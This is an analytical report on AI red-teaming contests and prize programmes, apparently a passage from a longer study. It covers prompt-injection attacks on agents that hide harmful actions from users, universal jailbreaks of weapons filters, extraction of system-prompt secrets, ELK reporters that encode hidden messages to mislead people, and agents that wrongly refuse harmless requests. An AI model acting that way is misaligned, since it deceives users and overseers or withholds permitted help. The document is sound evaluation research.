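Real tries are not independent, partly because attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds on 14.5% of tries and the other nine never succeed. The average success rate is still 1.45%, but an attacker picked at random now has only about a 10% chance of a break in 100 tries, because the skilled attackers are almost certain to succeed and the rest never do. The contest's participants did differ greatly. The top 100 made at least 46,000 of the 62,650 breaks on the leaderboard, or about three-quarters.

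Attempts by the same person are also linked. An attacker may fail dozens of times while refining a method, then find one that works repeatedly. Zou and colleagues collected successful attacks from the contest and replayed them against 19 models. With ten tries per scenario, the attacks broke most models in nearly every scenario. The contest's own success rate doesn't reflect this, because participants earned nothing for breaking the same model again in the same scenario.

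The 1.45% is best read as a measure of average effort, not as any particular attacker's chance of success. Across beginners and experts, participants averaged about 69 chats for each break of this model.

### Why rates from different contests don't compare

Gray Swan held a second agent contest in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

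Comparing that 0.5% with the earlier 1.45% doesn't show whether Anthropic made its models three times as hard to break, because the task had changed too. In the second contest, participants could attack only through data that the agent reads, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the harmful action from its user. These conditions made attacks harder, but it helped participants that they could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the extra filters that normally protect some of these models.

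Even within one contest, the success rate depends on what the organiser counts as an attempt. Participants in the second contest could try an attack, look at the response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission, and either would be reasonable to publish.

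Comparisons between models in the same contest are more reliable. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that nobody could single out a company's models. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates of successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was also well ahead on other measures. Participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

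Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, which removes most differences in the effort spent attacking each one. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. This somewhat favours the stronger models, because most of the attacks had originally broken weaker ones. The 44 replayed attacks that had originally broken Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. An attack that breaks a strong model is therefore more useful evidence, since it probably threatens the others too.

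The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that helped analyse the second contest, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests fill a gap left by fixed tests, because contestants adapt to the target as real attackers do. CAISI also thinks the differences between models can help people choose between them. The models' general ability had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the success rate, so a buyer could not have used it to predict these differences.

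### Anthropic's public test

In 2025, Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check users' messages and a model's replies and block material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

Anthropic first tested a prototype privately. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of those chosen took an active part (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Participants were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The paper estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours trying to find one, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic paid out $95,000,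 mostly for partial successes. None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

The prototype was also unusable, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refuses so much will stop many attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would work. Sharma and colleagues then built a less restrictive version, which refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than an unfiltered model did. In their sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 more refusals, which could be due to chance.

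From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone use a website to try to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of participants equals the number who passed the first question, so it seems to leave out people who passed none.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two had used methods that were not general enough. It paid the four a total of $55,000. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had beaten the filters. The prizes may have mattered as well as the extra time, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

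Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

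The programmer Simon Willison objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues set a high bar because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them. This is sensible for judging the overall danger, but an attacker may need help with only one or two steps. Their paper reports partial successes, and nine of the private reports passed the halfway standard on more than six questions.

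### What came after the test

Further testing found new weaknesses, and Anthropic redesigned the filters. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by how many "high-risk vulnerabilities" paid testers found. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to at least six of eight questions.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
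|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Anthropic built the final system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of queries. It also added less than a twentieth as much computation as the earlier design. These are large practical gains over a prototype that refused 44% of queries.

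There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break. If it were no better than the earlier design, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were no better than the two systems in the middle rows, a result this good would occur by luck about half the time. Counting queries also gives a careful expert's query the same weight as a beginner's, so the true uncertainty is larger.

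### Noisy judges and few questions

Contests and laboratory tests usually rely on a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that errors at this and other stages can make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly. They ran two popular judges on more than five million model responses, and the resulting attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

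A judge's false alarms matter more when attackers can try many times. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed attack in 1,000, someone who submits 1,000 failures has a 63% chance of scoring at least one false break. False alarms distort results most for the most robust models, because those models have few real breaks. Participants in the second Gray Swan contest made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it about 60 times. If they submitted a quarter of those attempts, the average across all models, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would account for about 30 of those 60 breaks.

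The actual error was probably much smaller, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged at most the wording of the reply. Appeals are a less complete remedy, because participants have a reason to appeal when the judge wrongly rejects their breaks, but nobody has a reason to when it wrongly accepts one.

A grader can also err by refusing to grade a submission. The grader in Anthropic's public test refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. It regraded the attempts of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

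Success rates are also less reliable when they come from few questions. Beyer and colleagues note that common collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 examples, and that some papers test 50 or fewer. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could be from 42% to 58%. Attack contests generate far more attempts but often have even fewer questions. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for attacks on agents that use tools such as email and shopping sites, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because it treats every chat as separate evidence, even though all the chats took place in the same 18 scenarios. A different 18 scenarios could easily produce a rate outside it. Difficulty can vary widely between questions. In Anthropic's private test, more than 30 reports got a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question,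 but only four got one to the hardest.

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Attacks can take hundreds of thousands of computing steps per request, so many university researchers could not run larger test sets, and a small set is enough when the effect is large. Automatic judges are imperfect, but people could not read millions of responses. Both arguments work well for the main finding of the Gray Swan contests, that every model breaks, because thousands of breaks cannot all be grading errors. They help little in deciding whether a model at 2.4% is really safer than one at 2.6%.

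### Who takes part, and what the prizes reward

Contestants are volunteers, and a few of them can decide the result. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest family contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, and worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If that person had not entered, the contest might have missed this weakness.

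The most dangerous attackers may not enter contests. A criminal with a working attack has good reason to keep it secret, and a government's experts are unlikely to compete for such small prizes. Among the ten leaders of the 2025 contest, the highest earner received $9,262 for a month of competition. Anthropic's private programme also screened applicants for ethical judgment, which is sensible when the subject is weapons but makes the participants less like the people the filters are meant to stop.

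Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single attack, because participants had information that real attackers usually lack. But that bound holds only for attackers with similar skill and persistence. A contest's rate can overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker and understate the danger from an expert, so it is not a reliable bound in either direction.

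Prizes also shape what contestants look for. In the 2025 agent contest, at least $83,500 went to people with the most breaks, and every break counted the same however hard or dangerous it was. Equal credit could have drawn everyone to the weakest models, but the scoring rule prevented much of that by counting only one break per person for each model and scenario. Anyone who wanted to win had to attack the strong models too, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in fact received more chats than any other model.

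The rule did not account for how serious each break was. Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, the number someone would get by breaking 21 models in all 44 scenarios, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. A panel of judges could instead reward the most serious discoveries, as in OpenAI's contest on its gpt-oss model. Anthropic's private test had a related problem, since participants received full credit for an answer with half the detail of an unfiltered one and had little reason to go further. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading scheme and often contained much less useful information than their scores implied.

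An attack contest also gives a model no credit for answering harmless requests. Gray Swan partly addressed this by paying $500 each to the 20 people who found the most cases of agents wrongly refusing harmless requests, but those refusals did not affect the models' ranking.

### The price of a reliable break

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ranks models by how much it costs to break them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it tested four leading models with the same automated attacks. Software combined known methods into new attacks and tried them on requests for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a field, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

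An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and one that worked only in the cyber field cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Suppose, for example, that each attack costs $2 to test and one in 100 is universal. The average price of finding a universal attack is then $200. If 1,500 attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 500 is universal, and so that the price is above about $1,000. For a model that never broke, the price is therefore a minimum that depends partly on how many attacks the tester could afford to run.

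This measure avoids several weaknesses of attack contests. Every model faces the same attacks, no model gets more attention because of a prize, and a single lucky answer doesn't count. A dollar figure is also easier to interpret than a percentage of chats. But unlike a person, the software doesn't learn from a refusal and adjust its next attempt. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices for Grok and Gemini are therefore convincing evidence that those models were easy to break, but the $14,000 figure is weak evidence of what a skilled person would need to spend on the other two.

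Gray Swan's relaunched contest of October 2026 kept the human attackers and made the targets more realistic. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and that Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants attacked agents in the software that companies use to run them. A success rate from this contest should therefore be a better measure of the security of the products customers use, but it will be harder to determine whether the model or the surrounding software is responsible for the result.

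Changes in who competes could also distort any trend. In the first Arena contest in 2024, skilled participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn. Models have become much more robust since then, but the pool of able attackers has shrunk. If breaks become rarer in future contests, organisers will need to check whether safeguards have improved or the best attackers have stopped entering.

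## Do defences that win robustness contests withstand new attackers?

Defences that win robustness contests usually don't withstand new attackers. In 2018, researchers took the published versions of the two best defences from a NeurIPS contest and, knowing how they worked, cut their accuracy to zero. In a 2024 contest on language models, attackers broke all 44 defences. A contest can show which defence did best against the people who attacked it, but that is weak evidence of how it will do against new attackers.

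### Robust accuracy

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a test score can be from a defence's true accuracy only when future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Attackers choose cases to make the defence fail, so a score of 95% against a fixed set of attacks doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy against new attacks.

The figure an organiser would like to know is *robust accuracy*, the average score under the worst attack the rules allow. For an image classifier, let S(x) contain every altered version of image x that an attacker may produce, for example by changing each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255. Then

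robust accuracy = average over images x of [ minimum over x′ in S(x) of c(x′) ],

where c(x′) is 1 if the classifier labels x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier gets credit for an image only if it is right about every allowed version.

Nobody can check every version, so a contest uses a limited set of attacks, each of which produces one allowed version of the image. The minimum over a few members of S(x) can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the measured accuracy is at least as high as robust accuracy on the same images. Adding an attack can lower the measured accuracy but can't raise it. Testing more images only makes the estimate of accuracy against the same attacks more precise.

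The way an organiser combines attacks can further inflate a defence's measured robustness. Suppose three attacks fool a classifier on 30, 30 and 40 of 100 images, with no overlap. The classifier's accuracy averages 66.7% across the three attacks and is 60% against the strongest one. But its robust accuracy is zero, because every image is vulnerable to one of the attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend using the most successful attack for each image, which correctly gives zero here.

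### The NeurIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain ran a contest from July to October 2017 on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, explain that researchers usually tested a defence against attacks they had chosen themselves. In a contest, independent teams would supply the attacks and have a reason to make them strong. Kurakin and colleagues considered a contest less conclusive than a mathematical proof of robustness, but much closer to real conditions than a test by the defence's own designers.

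Contestants in two of the three tracks wrote programs that altered images to make classifiers give either any wrong answer or a particular one. In the third track, they submitted classifiers meant to label the altered images correctly. The organisers collected new photographs, released 1,000 for practice and kept 5,000 secret for the final. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on the change to each pixel. They then ran every attack against every defence. The attackers could neither see the defences nor send them test images.

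The final had 156 attacks and 107 defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks that didn't crash or run out of time (145 of them, judging by the point totals). After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

| Place | Entry | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
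| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence classified about 95% of images correctly on average, but against one attack it got only 592 of the 5,000 images right. The defence with the best worst-case result came 24th. Averages were high partly because many attacks were weak. About half of the 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong answer did no better than the organisers' best example attack, which caused errors 35% of the time. The 65 attacks that aimed for a particular answer were generally weaker. A real attacker would use the strongest attack available, not pick one of the 145 at random.

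The baseline's 1.9% is not quite comparable with the other figures. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the baseline's developers released the model publicly after the first round, so attackers could study it in detail.

TSAIL, a team mainly from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defence used a neural network, called a denoiser, to remove the attacker's changes from an image before classifying it. According to its paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack. The second-placed team randomly resized each image and added a border of random width, hoping to disrupt the attacker's careful changes.

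Within months of the contest, researchers found a stronger attack that obeyed its limits on pixel changes. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports that the new attack fooled the top three defences and three baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack.

### What adaptive attackers did to the winners

TSAIL released its code and trained models, which let other researchers attack the denoiser with full knowledge of how it worked. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did so in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* and reduced its accuracy to 0%. They used an existing method unmodified and changed pixels by at most 4 steps, the smallest limit in the contest. They could also make the classifier give any wrong answer they chose.

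The second-placed team's method did no better. The strongest attack in the team's paper left a standard classifier with 32.8% accuracy. The team dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, with changes of about 8 steps.

| Defence | Average in the contest | Worst attack in the contest | Later adaptive attack |
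|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser (1st place) | 95.3% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Random resizing (2nd place) | 92.4% | 25.2% | 0.0% |

These later tests used the published versions of the defences, which may differ from the contest entries in details such as the number of classifiers. The attackers also had much more information than the contestants. TSAIL's members had acknowledged that their tests assumed an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, so security against one who doesn't is of little use.

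A blind test has some relevance to deployed systems because a company can keep its model secret. But even before anyone attacked the winning defence with full knowledge of it, a blind attacker in the contest had cut its accuracy to 11.8%, so secrecy alone was poor protection.

The contest was no worse than ordinary academic review at finding robust defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences, including the random resizing method, from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, another leading conference. All nine papers reported robustness against attackers with full access. Six defences failed completely and a seventh partly. The other two performed about as well as their papers had reported, with accuracies of 47% and 15% on small images. Adaptive attacks can therefore distinguish defences that partly work from those that only appear to.

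### A prize for surviving 90 days

Ian Goodfellow, who had helped organise the 2017 contest, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break its winner, then worked with others on a much stricter contest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple task in which a model labels a picture "bird", "bicycle" or "don't know". Attackers would receive the model and all its code, and could submit any picture that every human judge agreed obviously showed a bird or a bicycle.

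A single confident mistake would break a defence. The first defence to survive 90 days of open attack would win half of the prize pool, whose size the organisers had yet to decide. To stop models from answering "don't know" to everything, the rules required them to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of normal pictures. Each new defence also had to withstand every attack picture that contestants had already submitted.

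Searching for a single mistake is a far harder test of a model than measuring its average accuracy. Suppose a model is confidently wrong about one picture in 100,000. It has a 99% chance of making no such mistake on a test of 1,000 random pictures. But an attacker who has a copy of the model and tries 100,000 random pictures has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A skilled attacker wouldn't search at random, so their chance would probably be higher.

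The organisers first held a warm-up with three fixed attacks, to make sure somebody could beat them. Brown and colleagues expected many entries to be tailored to these attacks and fail against others. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a model that scored 100% against all three, according to the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The organisers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the main contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates that notice to April 2020 and the repository's last change to September 2020. The repository contains no record of a launch, cancellation or award, so the main contest apparently never took place.

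Surviving 90 days would not have proved that the model was robust either. As with any attack contest, the result would have depended on who tried, and the attackers' prizes were to be small. The rule also treated a model with one rare flaw much like a model with thousands. Brown and colleagues allowed for smaller prizes for shorter survival, which would have eased this problem. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest that also dropped the limit on how far attackers could change an image, but was meant to find better attacks.

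### Guarding a secret in a language model

In 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held a contest in which teams tried to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a secret (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). The secret was six random characters in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Teams could add instructions to the prompt and pass the model's replies through two filters, one written in ordinary code and one run by a language model.

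In the defence phase, 39 teams submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44, after testing whether the models could still answer ordinary questions. The attack phase began once the defences were final. Attackers could practise on every defence for as long as they liked, using a different secret. They then scored by extracting the real secret in as few conversations as possible, with at most ten guesses.

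Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. When a team attacked a particular defence, it eventually got the secret about half the time, in 610 of 1,186 pairings. On average, about 14 teams broke each defence. The success rate per conversation was much lower, because teams could try repeatedly, and only 4% of the 137,063 recorded conversations led to a correct guess.

The scoring rule drew attackers to the strongest defences. Each defence started with a value of 1, which the organisers multiplied by 0.85 each time another team broke the defence. The defence with the highest remaining value won. The organisers also multiplied attackers' points for a defence by its value, so breaking an unbroken defence was worth about five times as much as breaking one that ten teams had already broken. The ranking is therefore a fairly good guide to which defences were hardest to break, even though none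 was secure.

All three winning defences put false secrets in the prompt to mislead attackers. The most successful attackers figured out how each defence worked, including which secrets were false. Two of the three teams with winning defences also won prizes for attack, and many participants correctly guessed that other teams' defences would resemble their own.

The defenders had the advantage of knowing exactly which six characters to protect. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder when the forbidden content is a broad topic such as misinformation. But the rules also limited each part of a defence to 512 characters and didn't let teams retrain the models. Adaptive testing in 2025 and 2026 continued to show that most published defences for language models are much weaker than their original evaluations suggested.

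### Amazon's tournament

The defenders in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge could retrain their models and met the same opponents repeatedly. Three tournaments and a final took place between January and June 2025. In each tournament, every attacking bot held 200 conversations with every defending assistant, with up to five prompts per conversation. The attacker won a conversation if the assistant helped with a cyberattack or wrote Python code with a security flaw. An Amazon tool checked the code for flaws, and three human experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with a cyberattack.

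To discourage teams from building assistants that refuse everything, Sahai and colleagues combined safety and usefulness into one score:

score = share of conversations defended × (usefulness / 100)⁴.

Usefulness is the assistant's performance on harmless tasks as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. Because the score depends on the fourth power of usefulness, an assistant that loses a tenth of its usefulness loses about a third of its score. In the first tournament, one assistant defended 87.1% of its conversations, but its usefulness was only 74.7. It scored 27.1 and came fourth, behind a fully useful assistant that defended just 50.3%. With plain multiplication by usefulness, it would have scored 65 and come third. The formula therefore reflects a judgment about how much safety is worth, and changing that judgment can change the winner.

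By the third tournament, every assistant's usefulness was above 95, so safety mostly decided the ranking. But the score still averaged results over all five attackers, so it didn't show how each assistant did against individual attackers.

| Place in the third tournament | Defended, average over five attackers | Defended against the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 34.5% |
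| 3 | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 16.5% |

One attacking team did far better than the rest. It beat the second-placed assistant in about two-thirds of their conversations, while three other teams beat that assistant at most 1% of the time. The third-placed assistant held up best against its strongest attacker, even though nearly half of its losses in the tournament were technical failures rather than successful attacks. In 2017, too, the entry with the best worst-case result did not come first.

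The two leading assistants helped with a cyberattack in only three and four of their 1,000 conversations, but wrote flawed code in 143 and 167. Some of the improvement in code safety may have been specific to the contest, because one defending team trained the part of its system that repaired code using feedback from the same Amazon tool that scored the contest. An assistant trained this way may learn to avoid only the flaws that tool detects, rather than to write secure code in general.

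Team rankings changed a lot from one tournament to the next. Sahai and colleagues think this happened because defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them, which hurt the most successful attackers and helped the weakest defenders. They also report that the assistants became steadily safer against attacks like those they had already faced. The leader's defence rate was 90.1% in the first tournament and 85.4% in the third, but the attackers were improving too, so these scores don't directly measure the assistants' progress.

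AlquistCoder entered the final as the top seed, according to Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025). In the final, eight experts also attacked the assistants by hand, then chose the winners using both their own experience and the automatic scores. PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois, won the $250,000 first prize for defence, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025), and AlquistCoder came second.

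### Did the broken winners teach the field how to test?

Some evidence suggests that a winning defence can be useful even after it is broken, because researchers learn from its failure how to test the next one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) both cite Athalye and Carlini's attack on the 2017 winner. Brown and colleagues contrasted their open rules with those of the 2017 contest, and cited Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's work as a reason for giving attackers full access.

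Later contests gave attackers more opportunity to respond. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*, defences in the 2018 successor to the NeurIPS contest faced the five best current attacks, which the organisers updated every two weeks. Under AIcrowd's published rules, an attack could also query a defence up to 1,000 times per image.

| Contest | Attackers' access to a defence | Basis for ranking defences |
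|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | None | Average over all attacks |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 1,000 queries per image | Results against the five best current attacks |
| Unrestricted challenge (planned) | Full code and model | Days without a confident mistake |
| SaTML 2024 | Unlimited practice conversations | Number of teams that broke it |
| Nova 2025 | 200 practice conversations per opponent, from the second tournament on | Average over five attackers, adjusted for usefulness |

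Amazon's contest again scored defenders by their average result across attackers, a method that had hidden the 2017 winner's weakness. Attackers could practise, but the rules banned manual changes between practice and the scored round, so only bots that adapted automatically could use what they learned. Amazon also built a new model for the defenders so that attackers couldn't obtain a copy. These choices suit a company that will keep its own model secret, but they don't test what would happen if the model leaked.

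The 2017 contest was also only partly responsible for the lesson. In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner had already broken ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and most of the defences that failed in 2018 came from academic papers, not contests. The contest provided a prominent example, with working code that anyone could attack. That helped researchers improve their tests, but someone who had adopted the winning denoiser for protection would still have had to replace it.

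## Can prizes help where progress has no numerical score?

Judged prizes have produced useful ideas, test questions and benchmarks, but none of those described here has led to a solution to a major safety problem. Experts often disagree about which of two good research proposals is better, so winning a judged prize is only modest evidence that an entry is better than its close rivals.

Much of AI safety has no score that an organiser could compute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples. Research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, and nobody can yet check those forecasts. Research on deception requires establishing what a model believes and intends, which is itself an unsolved problem. Other faults, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks, have public benchmarks, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner could give their AI agents a leaderboard to climb.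 Where no such benchmark exists, organisers have asked for written proposals, new benchmarks or newly discovered failures, and had a panel choose the winners.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a room with a camera. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that answers truthfully gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. But if a thief takes the diamond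 and makes the camera show a false picture, the second kind of reporter says the diamond is safe, even if the predictor's internal state contains the information that it is gone.

ARC judged proposals by looking for counterexamples, which are possible situations in which the training method would produce the wrong kind of reporter. Its rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed the counterexamples it already had. A contestant could win $5,000 without solving the problem, as long as the proposal withstood every listed counterexample and ARC had to think of a new one. A proposal ARC hadn't considered before could earn $50,000 if it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

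For example, the most popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The truth about the room should be more helpful than a person's mistaken beliefs about it. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, which would help the other system while still misleading people. ARC thought such a code would almost always be available, and gave proposals with this weakness only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

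Other contestants blocked simple codes by limiting the possible answers and requiring those answers to agree with each other. To defeat these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in its choice among many consistent but false accounts of the world. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so these versions won prizes.

Another winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. A reporter that imitates human beliefs would change its answer abruptly once a thief became too quick for the camera. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so a truthful reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

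ARC received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC described counterexamples to all the main families of winning proposals. Most entries took approaches that ARC had already considered, and it lists 16 people or teams under one idea, helping another AI system. ARC later published a paper on how to formalise the "presumption of independence", another open problem that it called central to its approach. The presumption is roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to.

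Anyone can check the reasoning behind a counterexample, just as anyone can check a successful attack on a safeguard. If nobody finds a counterexample, the judges may simply have missed it. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case and acknowledged that its counterexamples might never come up in practice, so a proposal that failed by this standard could still work on real models. The contest did not test whether any proposal would.

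### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 to 2023 paid for tasks on which larger models did worse, because such tasks might reveal that training teaches models something harmful. Each entry was a set of at least 300 test questions (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). One winning task redefined π as 462 and then asked questions that depended on the new value. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to use the usual value.

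The contest produced many numbers, but no single score could decide the winners. Reviewers rated each entry from 1 to 5 on the strength of the trend, the harm the failure could cause, what it revealed about language models, its novelty, how surprising it was, and how well the questions covered the task. The organisers then decided the prizes.

The organisers also guarded against misleading entries. Contestants developed their questions on public models such as GPT-3 and might have fitted them to those models' quirks, so Anthropic and DeepMind ran the entries on private models. Contestants could also have made larger models seem to fail more often by marking wrong answers as correct, so the organisers paid people to answer a sample of each winning task. These answers matched the contestants' labels at least 98% of the time.

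The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. They withheld the five second prizes of $20,000 and the grand prize of $100,000 because no entry had shown convincingly enough that the failure it identified would matter in the real world. In total, they paid about $55,000 of a possible $250,000.

This caution looks sensible in hindsight, because many of the trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose again as the models grew, and on one it simply improved. Adding one worked example to each prompt eliminated the four remaining downward trends.

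Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In one winning entry, models had to round a number to two significant digits, but one of the options was rounded to two decimal places. Small models guess, while medium-sized models have learned to round to decimal places and consistently choose that option, so they do worse than chance. The largest models can tell significant digits from decimal places.

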